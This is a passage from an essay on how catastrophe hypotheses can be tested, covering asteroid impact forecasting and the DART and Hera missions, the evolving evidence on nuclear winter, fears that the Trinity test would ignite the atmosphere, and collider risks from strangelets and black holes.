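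Good forecasting should often produce a probability that triples and then falls to nearly zero, though this may look like guesswork. Early measurements of an asteroid's orbit leave a long strip of places where it could be on the day of a possible collision. Suppose the strip is 1.3 million kilometres long, the Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies somewhere on it, and the asteroid is equally likely to be at any position. The chance of a collision is then 1%. If better measurements shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If further measurements shorten the strip so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to nearly zero. The chance changes because astronomers know the asteroid's path more precisely, even though the path itself has stayed the same.

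For most asteroids whose estimated chance of impact reaches 3%, the estimate should therefore fall to zero, but about three in a hundred should hit. If none did over a long series, the forecasters would be overstating the danger. So far they have had too few cases at that level to tell. But they have correctly predicted impacts by much smaller objects. In October 2008 they found an asteroid about four metres wide less than a day before it reached the Earth, and calculated that it would come down over northern Sudan. It did, and searchers later collected pieces from the desert.

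The Moon was harder to rule out, because 2024 YR4 had faded from view and nobody expected to see it again before 2028. Astronomers then worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope might just detect it on two dates in February 2026. It did, and they calculated that the asteroid will miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports. (ESA is the European Space Agency.)

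Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, estimates that the asteroid is about 61 metres wide and rules out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a hundred years. Farnocchia also considers how sunlight could alter the asteroid's path. The surface absorbs heat and re-emits it in a slightly different direction, which pushes the asteroid very gently. The effect is too weak to matter soon, but later encounters may make it measurable. Astronomers know that it adds a small error to their forecasts, and they have a theory of how that error grows.

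### A trial on a harmless asteroid

Scientists have also tested a way to prevent an impact. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft, which weighed a little over half a tonne, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. Dimorphos used to orbit Didymos every 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the collision cut this by 33 minutes, much more than predicted. The impact changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, according to *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026).

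That push is enough to save a city or a country if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed also changes how long it takes to orbit the Sun, so the displacement keeps growing. After ten years, a lone asteroid given the same push would be very roughly 2,500 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so preventing a head-on collision would take a harder push or more warning.

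Engineers describe how well such an impact works by a number, β, which compares the momentum that the asteroid gains with the momentum that the spacecraft brings. In simplified form,

β = *M* Δ*v* / (*m* *u*),

where *M* is the asteroid's mass, Δ*v* the change in its speed, *m* the spacecraft's mass and *u* its speed at impact. If the spacecraft just buried itself in the asteroid, β would be 1. Rock that flies off backwards pushes the asteroid forwards, as exhaust pushes a rocket, and makes β larger.

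DART weighed about 580 kilograms and was moving at 6,100 metres per second. If Dimorphos has a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre, its mass is about 4.3 billion kilograms, and β comes to

(4.3 × 10⁹ × 0.0027) / (580 × 6,100) ≈ 3.3.

Andrew Cheng and colleagues, who also allowed for the angles of the impact and the debris, obtained a β of 3.6 in 2023. But nobody had measured Dimorphos's mass, and they thought β could be from 2.2 to 4.9 depending on the asteroid's density. The debris had clearly contributed more to the push than the spacecraft itself, but it was uncertain how much more, and how the method would work on another asteroid.

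ESA's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in November 2026 to find out. Researchers had already simulated the collision and compared the results with observations from DART and telescopes. *Physical properties of asteroid Dimorphos as derived from the DART impact* reported that the best match was a loose pile of rubble that the impact had deformed all over, and suggested that Hera might find a reshaped asteroid rather than a well-defined crater.

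Hera's first results, which ESA presented on 25 November, match this only in part. DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a stadium-sized crater that spans the asteroid's whole width, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). The rest of the surface looks much as it did before. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders surround it and its companion, Didymos. The mission's scientists cannot yet say whether the impact threw out the boulders, according to HeadTopics' *Hera spacecraft reveals stadium-size crater and unexpected boulders at asteroid Dimorphos*.

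The calculation of β still lacks the mass of Dimorphos, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* explains. Hera is supposed to measure it during a six-month survey. According to ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026), Hera was due to move to within about 13 kilometres in December 2026 and release two small satellites in January 2027, one with radar to look inside an asteroid for the first time.

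DART was an excellent partial test. It showed that people can hit a small asteroid and move it, which many had believed but nobody had tried. The result also surprised its designers, although they understood the physics of collisions well and had chosen the target themselves. A solid asteroid, or one ten times as wide, might respond differently, so engineers would want more trials before relying on the method.

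### What a new technology lacks

Supporters of a catastrophe hypothesis sometimes compare their warning to an asteroid warning. The stakes are comparable, but most of the kinds of evidence that support an asteroid warning are unavailable for a technology that nobody has built.

Craters help us estimate how often asteroids hit Earth, but a new technology has no such record. Nobody can work out how often superintelligences destroy the species that build them, because there are no known cases. Andreessen and Barnett count older technologies instead. The next asteroid will be much like earlier ones, but a superintelligence may be nothing like earlier technologies.

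Astronomers also learned what such impacts do by watching a comet strike Jupiter, whereas no one has observed another civilisation build a superintelligence.

Researchers also can't survey machines that don't exist yet. An asteroid due in 2032 is already in orbit, and a telescope can measure it today. A future AI's characteristics depend partly on decisions that engineers and governments haven't made yet, so better measurement may not narrow the range of outcomes as it narrowed the predicted path of 2024 YR4. A few known forces determine nearly all of an asteroid's motion, but no law comparable to gravity connects the present state of AI to its future behaviour. A new technology is more like the short circuit, whose outcome depends on many other conditions.

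Small accidents and deliberate trials are the two supports that carry over, at least in part. Weaker versions of a technology can fail without killing everyone, just as a small asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk without causing a global catastrophe, and engineers can run tests on them, as NASA did on Dimorphos. But small asteroids were informative partly because scientists also had evidence of the large impact at the end of the Cretaceous. With only small examples, they would have had to extrapolate from damage such as broken windows to the effects of much larger impacts.

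NASA also knew before the launch that its trial was safe. Its engineers were unsure how far Dimorphos would move, but given the orbits, no plausible result would send it towards the Earth. For some experiments with a new technology, the dispute is about whether the trial itself is safe.

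## Nuclear winter: testing a causal chain link by link

Nuclear winter has more precedent than superintelligence, which nobody has built, but less than asteroid impacts, which have happened many times. Cities have burned, smoke has circled the globe and cold summers have ruined harvests, but never in sequence on the scale the hypothesis describes. Scientists have therefore studied each step separately.

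The hypothesis is a chain of six claims:

1. Nuclear strikes would set cities on fire.
2. The fires would make millions of tonnes of soot, the black carbon particles that form in a flame.
3. Much of the soot would rise into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air that begins about 8 kilometres up at the poles and 17 at the equator.
4. It would stay there for years, because no rain falls there to wash it out.
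5. It would block enough sunlight to cool the ground.
6. Harvests would fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

The dam calculation also applies to this chain, but the links here are matters of degree. A city fire always makes some soot, and the dispute is mostly about how much.

### From winter to autumn

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published "Twilight at Noon" in the journal *Ambio*. They had set out to study how a nuclear war would damage the ozone layer, and realised that smoke from burning forests and oil might darken the Northern Hemisphere for weeks.

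In December 1983, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (TTAPS) added smoke from burning cities and calculated the effect on temperature. Their main scenario produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, including 70 million tonnes of black carbon, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress. TTAPS concluded that temperatures far inland could fall to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer.

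Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds or oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model, in which the oceans gave off stored heat and winds carried it inland. A July war still cooled the northern continents by about 10°C, enough to ruin crops, but it no longer caused a deep freeze. People began to speak of a nuclear autumn. Sagan and his colleagues later repeated their own calculations and also lowered their estimate of the threat, according to Truthdig's *Nuclear War Would Set Off Climate Catastrophe*.

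Researchers made this first correction by improving their models, without observing any new fire or cold summer. Comparing models can reveal what some of them leave out, but not whether a real city would burn as the modellers assume.

### How cities burn

The best evidence about burning cities comes from the Second World War. In Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima, separate fires merged into a firestorm, in which a column of rising hot air draws in wind from every side and nearly everything flammable burns. The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki did not cause a firestorm. The fire there covered about a quarter of the area burned in Hiroshima, perhaps because hills shielded parts of the city and there was less to burn.

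Researchers in 1965 proposed four conditions for a firestorm: at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, a wind below 3.6 metres per second, and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. The fuel threshold is their estimate of the fuel density in Hiroshima, so it is based on one city. Hamburg had about 156 kilograms per square metre. American residential districts average about 13, counting the open space between buildings, while commercial districts average 24 and industrial ones 44.

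The National Academies committee didn't know of any climate study that had applied these conditions. Most modellers assume that every bomb starts a mass fire, which the committee considers unlikely.

The amount of soot that a fire puts into the stratosphere is roughly

*A* × *F* × *C* × *E* × *S*,

where *A* is the area that burns, *F* the fuel on each square metre, *C* the fraction of that fuel consumed, *E* the soot from each kilogram consumed, and *S* the share of the soot that gets high enough. Hiroshima's firestorm covered 11.65 square kilometres. If it consumed all 39 kilograms on each square metre, and each kilogram made 20 grams of soot, it produced about 9,000 tonnes.

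Toon and his colleagues use that figure of 20 grams. Measurements of burning buildings suggest about 7.7 grams, and forest fires produce only about half a gram. Oil produces much more soot. Researchers who measured burning slicks from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill got 39 and 53 grams. Nobody has measured the figure for a whole city, which could be above or below 20 because a modern city contains plastics and fuel as well as timber.

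### The oil fires of Kuwait

Hamburg's smoke rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, about where the stratosphere begins over Germany. There are few other observations of smoke from wartime fires. A much larger natural experiment seemed imminent in January 1991, when Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait threatened to blow up its oil wells.

Several of the scientists who had developed the nuclear winter hypothesis, including Sagan, Turco and Crutzen, warned of severe effects well beyond the Gulf. Sagan said on the television programme *Nightline* that sunlight might heat the black smoke and lift it into the upper atmosphere, where it could spread and damage farming across South Asia. He compared the possible result to the aftermath of Tambora's 1815 eruption, which gave Europe and New England a "year without a summer". The physicist Fred Singer, who appeared with him, thought the smoke would rise less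 than a kilometre and that rain would remove it within days.

The troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and firefighters put out the last of them in November. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew instruments through the smoke that spring. Over parts of the Gulf it absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight, and Sagan later wrote that temperatures there had fallen by 4 to 6°C. But most of the smoke stayed below about six kilometres. There was less of it than expected, it was less black, and it didn't stay in the air for long. South Asia's harvests were not harmed. Singer had underestimated how high the smoke would rise, but he was right about the global effect. Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

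Defenders of nuclear winter can say that the Kuwait oil fires tested something else. Hundreds of separate fires scattered across oil fields don't drive smoke upwards as a single firestorm does. They also released their soot slowly. Hobbs and Radke estimated 3,400 tonnes a day, or less than 0.9 million tonnes even over eight months, while studies of a war between India and Pakistan assume about 5 million tonnes within days. On this view, the forecast failed because of the auxiliary assumption that sunlight would lift the smoke before rain removed it.

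This defence is mostly right, but the result still matters. In the main TTAPS scenario, about 94% of the smoke started below seven kilometres, much like the smoke over Kuwait. TTAPS could still argue that so much smoke at once would calm the air and suppress the rain, an effect the oil fires were too small to test. But their critics now had a real case in which black smoke at those heights didn't last.

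If the smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asian harvests had failed, nearly everyone would have taken it as support for nuclear winter, so the opposite result must count against the hypothesis, at least a little. Suppose the oil smoke had a 30% chance of reaching the stratosphere if the hypothesis was true and a 10% chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio for the smoke not reaching it is then 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, which should have lowered a 50% confidence in nuclear winter to about 44%. The result counted more heavily against the forecasters, who had presented an untested assumption as a reason for alarm.

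### Smoke that did rise

Sagan's mechanism turned out to be real. In August 2017, intense wildfires in British Columbia created thunderclouds that carried smoke about 12 kilometres up. Sunlight warmed the soot, which warmed the air around it, and the smoke rose to 23 kilometres over the next two months. It stayed in the stratosphere for almost nine months. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* points out that the climatologist Alan Robock and his colleagues had shown this "self-lofting" in simulations of nuclear war in 2007. This successful prediction counts in the theory's favour by Lakatos's standard.

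The smoke in the plume disappeared faster than a standard model had predicted, apparently because sunlight and ozone broke down the organic material mixed with the soot.

The Australian fires of 2019–20 produced much more smoke. It rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020, and some of it reached 35. The National Academies committee combined satellite estimates to calculate that the fires produced 7.5 million tonnes of smoke particles and that about 1.1 million tonnes reached the stratosphere. It estimated the share that reached the stratosphere at 28%, plus or minus 27 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 55%.

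The evidence from the Kuwait fires and the wildfires is consistent if the smoke's fate depends on its starting height. Smoke that starts near the stratosphere can escape the rain and keep rising, which smoke starting a few kilometres up usually can't do. How high the fire itself lifts the smoke is therefore critical for nuclear winter.

Predicting a nuclear winter still requires extrapolating far beyond observed wildfires. Only about 2.5% of the Australian smoke was black carbon, so roughly 30,000 tonnes of it reached the stratosphere. In the regional war scenario, the figure is 5 million tonnes, more than 150 times as much. Some modellers also assume that nuclear smoke would be pure black carbon, which would rise faster and last longer than any observed wildfire smoke.

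### Cold summers and failed harvests

Volcanoes provide the best test of what happens once particles are in the stratosphere. Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in June 1991. Early in 1992, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA predicted that the volcano's particles would cool the Earth by about half a degree by the end of the year, and they did. The forecast could easily have failed, and it tested some of the same physics that nuclear winter depends on.

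Volcanic particles are an imperfect match for soot because they mainly reflect sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it and heats the air. Volcanic particles have an e-folding time of about two years, meaning that about 37% remain after two years. Soot should last longer because it rises, but models disagree about how much longer. For 5 million tonnes of soot, the National Academies report gives an e-folding time of two to three years in one model and about eight in another. After five years, about 14% of the soot would remain in the first model (assuming an e-folding time of two and a half years) and about 54% in the second.

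The loss of sunlight is easier to calculate. Each million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, up to about 5 million, removes about 2.7 watts of sunlight from every square metre of the Earth's surface. Five million tonnes would therefore remove 13.5 watts per square metre, or about 7% of the average sunlight at the ground. Beyond that, each extra tonne has a smaller effect because less light is left to block. Physicists understand well how light passes through air, but they are less sure of the size, shape and composition of the soot particles, which determine how much light the particles absorb.

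The city fires of the Second World War offer a possible check on this causal chain. American bombers burned 461 square kilometres of Japanese cities in 1945. In 2018, Robock and Brian Zambri looked for a resulting drop in temperature. They estimated that the war's city fires produced about half a million tonnes of soot, which should have cooled the Earth by 0.1 to 0.2°C. The temperature record is consistent with a dip of that size, but ordinary variation could hide or imitate it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, meaning the evidence hardly favours either side.

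Tambora is the precedent for the effect on harvests. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) reports a prediction that a regional war would shorten the growing season by up to 20 days across much of the Northern Hemisphere in the first year. In 2020 Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues ran several crop models with about 1.8°C of cooling, the effect of 5 million tonnes of soot. In the models, worldwide production of the main grains and soybeans fell by about 12% in a single year, four times the largest drop on record.

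Whether a drop like that would cause famine depends on how people respond as well as how crops do. Governments might share grain or ban exports, and farmers might or might not switch crops in time. Crop scientists have spent decades studying gradual warming, but they can't simply reverse those results to learn what sudden cooling would do.

### The dispute over a regional war

Most of the recent argument concerns a war in which India and Pakistan drop a hundred roughly Hiroshima-sized bombs on each other's cities. Robock and colleagues (2007) found in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* that such a war would bring years of cooling and reduced rainfall, although it would use less than 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the same war for *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons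 exchange* and found only small, brief temperature changes, mainly around the Arctic.

Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. The groups' inputs differ as follows:

| Input | Robock, Toon and colleagues | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 11 tonnes per inhabitant, adjusted by region | About 10 kg per square metre, based on a suburb of Atlanta |
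| Fire | A firestorm that consumes all the fuel in the target area | A simulated fire that spreads or dies down |
| Soot per kg of fuel | 20 g | 1,000 g, as a deliberate upper limit |
| Total soot | 5 million tonnes | Up to 3.69 million tonnes |
| Starting height | Just below the stratosphere | Mostly much lower |

The two groups reach similar soot totals but disagree by a factor of nearly seventy about how much of the cities would burn. At 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, 5 million tonnes of soot requires 250 million tonnes of burnt fuel. At 1,000 grams, the Los Alamos total requires less than 4 million. Los Alamos partly obscured this difference by assuming that all the carbon in the fuel turns into soot. With realistic soot figures, the war it modelled would have almost no effect on the climate. If Toon's group used the measured figure for burning buildings, its 5 million tonnes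 would fall to about 1.9 million.

Robock's group objected that an American suburb is a poor model for the centre of Karachi or Mumbai. The Los Alamos group replied that burning doesn't increase in proportion to fuel density, because the middle of the fire runs short of oxygen.

The first group's fuel estimate is also open to question. If each of the hundred fires covered the same area as Hiroshima's, 5 million tonnes of soot would require about 215 kilograms of fuel per square metre of ground, even more than in Hamburg. Parts of Mumbai are crowded enough to reach that figure, assuming 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant. But a survey of homes in Kanpur, in northern India, found an average of 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. At that rate, a bombed district would need about seven storeys of housing over all its ground, including the streets. Shops and warehouses hold more fuel than homes,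 so the survey doesn't refute the estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the amount of fuel per square metre, which surveyors could measure.

Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated the same war at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory. The result depended on the fuel. Fires in dense urban areas cooled the Earth by 1 to 1.5°C, according to ZME Science, while suburban fires had little or no effect. Because a second weapons laboratory found that cooling was possible, it is hard to dismiss the Los Alamos result as what such a laboratory would naturally find.

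The best way to decide between the groups would probably be to measure, from aircraft and satellites, the height and blackness of the smoke from a large fire in a dense modern city in light winds. Los Alamos would have to revise its fire model if the smoke rose straight into the stratosphere, and Robock and Toon would have to revise theirs if it stalled a few kilometres up despite ample fuel. Nobody would start such a fire as an experiment, but an earthquake might cause one. The fires that destroyed more than 16,000 buildings around Los Angeles in January 2025 weren't a good test, because very strong winds drove them and a firestorm needs nearly still air.

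Without waiting for a disaster, researchers can survey the fuel in South Asian cities, burn furnished buildings and heaps of rubble, and measure the soot. These tests would narrow the range of plausible inputs, but they wouldn't show how thousands of fires behave when they merge.

### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee reviewed the evidence for each link, from the war itself to its effects on society. It ran no simulations of its own and didn't say how likely a nuclear winter is.

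Many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of large warheads, more than the world now has. The committee proposed four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It thought it more realistic that countries would use about half their weapons than all of them. It found that the fires and their smoke were among the least understood parts of the chain. Nobody has good maps of urban fuel, fire models perform poorly in cities, and most nuclear studies assume much more soot per kilogram of fuel than researchers have measured from burning forests or buildings.

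The committee was more confident about how high the smoke would rise. Atmospheric models can predict a plume's height if modellers know how hot and how large the fire is, but they don't know this for a bombed city. Water vapour can also lift a plume several kilometres higher by releasing heat as it condenses. In the committee's view, how much soot the resulting rain would remove is still a major unknown, and no measurements exist for soot from nuclear fires.

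The committee called scientists' understanding of the climate system "relatively robust". It was confident that more smoke would mean less sunlight, but much less sure about crops, food markets and human behaviour. It warned that uncertainty accumulates along the chain. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists do for global warming. At the launch, the committee asked researchers to study the range of possible outcomes rather than the extremes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

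Scientists are divided about how nuclear war would affect climate, as Ross (2025) notes in the subtitle of *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, but few doubt that several million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth. They disagree about whether a war would put that much soot there.

A second review is under way by an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which the UN General Assembly set up in December 2024. The panel must report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It has 21 experts, and its remit includes radiation, which the American committee's did not. In April 2026 its chair, the physicist Ana María Cetto, described the work at an event covered in Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026). The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York the same week.

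Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair of the panel and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters at its first meeting that the panel hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. None of the studies of a regional war reaches a conclusion close to that. By Mayo's standard, such a finding would count for little if the panel had settled on it in advance. Tomonaga is only one of the panel's 21 members, and readers will be able to check its report against the American one.

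The nuclear winter hypothesis has changed a great deal without a nuclear war, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that catastrophe hypotheses are untestable. In 1983 it predicted summer temperatures far below freezing. Three years later, better models had removed the deep freeze. After 1991 nobody could assume that black smoke would always rise, though wildfires later showed that it sometimes does. Experts still disagree most about how a bombed city would burn, which is also where they have the fewest observations.

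## Experiments feared to be catastrophes: the Trinity test and particle colliders

Nobody will burn a hundred cities to test whether the smoke would cool the Earth, but physicists have more than once run an experiment that some people feared would end the world. Running the experiment was the decisive test, or close to it, so they had to judge beforehand, from theory and safer observations, whether it would kill everyone.

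### Igniting the atmosphere

As early as 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). Fusion releases energy, so each patch of burning air might ignite the next until the whole atmosphere had burned. The bomb's makers ran the decisive test, code-named Trinity, when they exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

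Physicists had worked on the question during the war. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, which summarized the earlier calculations. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report correctly, but Hackaday mistakenly places it about six months before the test.

The three physicists compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. They worried most about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, but they repel each other electrically, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires enormous heat. Hot nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give it off as radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that nearly all of it escapes. If the air loses energy faster than fusion supplies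 it, the reaction stops.

They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, so the fire should always go out. But it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over a hundred billion degrees. They found this disquieting, since a modest error in the physics could mean the true ratio was below 1.

The real margin was larger for two reasons. First, a bomb would have to heat about a thousand cubic metres of air to that temperature, because fusion products would escape from a smaller volume before they could heat it. That would take the energy of roughly 1.5 tonnes of completely burned bomb material, while the Trinity bomb burned little more than a kilogram. Second, in such a large volume, the radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off more energy.

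The physicists had also deliberately overestimated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that any two that touched would fuse. In similar reactions that had been measured, such as those between nitrogen and neutrons, the effective target was at most about a sixteenth of the size they had assumed.

They still admitted that the fire might spread in some more complicated way than they had allowed for, and they thought the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". Physicists can do some of that work without any risk to the atmosphere by firing a few nitrogen nuclei at others in a laboratory and counting how many fuse, which tests the most uncertain step in the argument.

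Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck about the decision to go ahead. According to her 1959 account, he would have called off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), could find no calculation that would yield such a figure. Konopinski and his colleagues had given no probability. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

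The atmosphere did not ignite in 1945, nor in 1961, when the Soviet Union exploded a bomb about two thousand times as powerful. By then physicists had already rejected the hypothesis for ordinary scientific reasons, not because they thought it untestable. They had worked out what ignition would require and found that the requirement could not be met.

### Strangelets and the Moon

In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, started up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would make strangelets, which nobody has ever seen. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down, and a strangelet would also contain a third, the strange quark.

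Kent lists five conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable, and negatively charged strangelets would have to be possible. The collider would have to produce one, and the strangelet would have to survive slowing down in the surrounding matter. It would then have to attract and absorb positively charged nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists generally find the arguments against the first three conditions convincing, but if those arguments are wrong, the last two are plausible.

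Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson went through a similar list of conditions in a commentary quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). They thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that RHIC could create even tiny strangelets. They also wrote, in a passage Kent quotes, that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough to assuage our fears of this total disaster". They wanted evidence from nature as well as theory.

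The evidence came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used them in 1983 to answer a different fear, vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if it isn't, a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Hut and Rees argued that if a collider could trigger this, cosmic rays would almost certainly have done so long ago.

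The Moon has no air to shield it, so cosmic rays hit its surface directly, and it has survived for 4.5 billion years. This is a huge natural experiment, but its collisions differ from those at Brookhaven. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and the debris can end up nearly at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the debris keeps moving very fast, and a strangelet might break up before it came to a stop.

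Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets these collisions produced, and some would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them, so astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From the number astronomers do see, the three calculated that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was less than 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million.

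### Kent's objection to the bounds

Kent did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. He objected that physicists had treated these upper limits as reassuring without asking how low a limit needs to be. An upper limit is not an estimate. The true risk may well be zero, but someone who relies on the limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the limit allows. With six billion people alive at the time, that means accepting

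2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 members of the public.

Dar and his colleagues had also written that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. Their limit on the risk works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which allows up to about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that period. A second team, led by Wit Busza, had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this wording, the team dropped it and stressed that they were relying on the theoretical arguments. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version.

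De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. But insurers and safety regulators make the same kind of calculation. British rules on nuclear waste rejected any annual risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Kent calculated that the equivalent risk of killing everyone is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, before counting future generations.

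That standard is extremely demanding. Kent cites a risk of about 10⁻⁸ a year that an asteroid ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth, which is ten million times higher. He also accepts that an experiment's benefits might justify a larger risk. But whoever carries the burden of proof, an upper limit of one in fifty million is not enough by itself to show that a risk to everyone alive is negligible. The case for RHIC's safety also depended on the theory of strange matter.

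### Black holes and white dwarfs

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a different fear, that it might make microscopic black holes. In some theories, space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. If one of these theories is right, the LHC might squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to make a black hole. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted. But nobody has observed a black hole doing this, and critics asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

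Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, thought the case that microscopic black holes evaporate was very strong, but assumed for the sake of argument that they don't. Cosmic rays had presumably been making such black holes on Earth for billions of years. Many would be electrically charged at first, because the quarks that formed them are charged. A charged black hole would lose energy to the matter around it and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so if charged black holes were dangerous, neither body should have lasted this long.

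A neutral black hole could escape this argument, because it would pass through the Earth with hardly any interaction. To make an object of mass *M* by hitting a stationary proton of mass *m*, a cosmic-ray particle needs an energy of at least

*M*² / 2*m*,

with the masses expressed as energies. The heaviest black hole the LHC could make has a mass of 14,000 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts), and a proton has a mass of about 0.94 GeV. The energy required is therefore about 10⁸ GeV, and the black hole carries nearly all of it away. It would cross the Earth in about a twenty-fifth of a second. A black hole from the LHC might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it, so the Earth's survival under cosmic rays doesn't settle whether neutral black holes are dangerous.

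Giddings and Mangano looked for stars dense enough to stop the fast black holes that cosmic rays might produce. A white dwarf, the remains of a star like the Sun, has roughly the Sun's mass in a ball the size of the Earth. A neutron star has even more mass in a ball about twenty kilometres across. If neutral black holes could consume the Earth before the Sun dies, the ones cosmic rays make in these stars should have destroyed the stars long ago.

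How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger short-range form to the familiar one. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies, even at the fastest rate the physics allows. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, even black holes growing at the slowest rate would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. These two ranges overlap and together cover every possible distance, so no dangerous case is left.

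Neutron stars turned out to be poor evidence because their strong magnetic fields can sap the energy of cosmic rays before the rays hit the surface, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Some white dwarfs have the same problem, but Giddings and Mangano identified eight with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. They concluded that the black holes posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

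In Cleland's terms, the eight white dwarfs are traces. They also provide a severe test of the hypothesis without anyone having to switch on the collider, because the hypothesis implies that they should be gone.

### Does survival count as evidence?

The white dwarfs are also better evidence than the Earth because people would still be around to notice if they were missing. A selection effect distorts evidence when some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that this undermines the usual inference from the Earth's long survival. If something destroyed a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, anyone alive to think about it would still live in one of the few lucky regions and look back on a long, safe past. If people would see the same past whether such disasters were rare or common, that past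 seems to be very weak evidence that they are rare.

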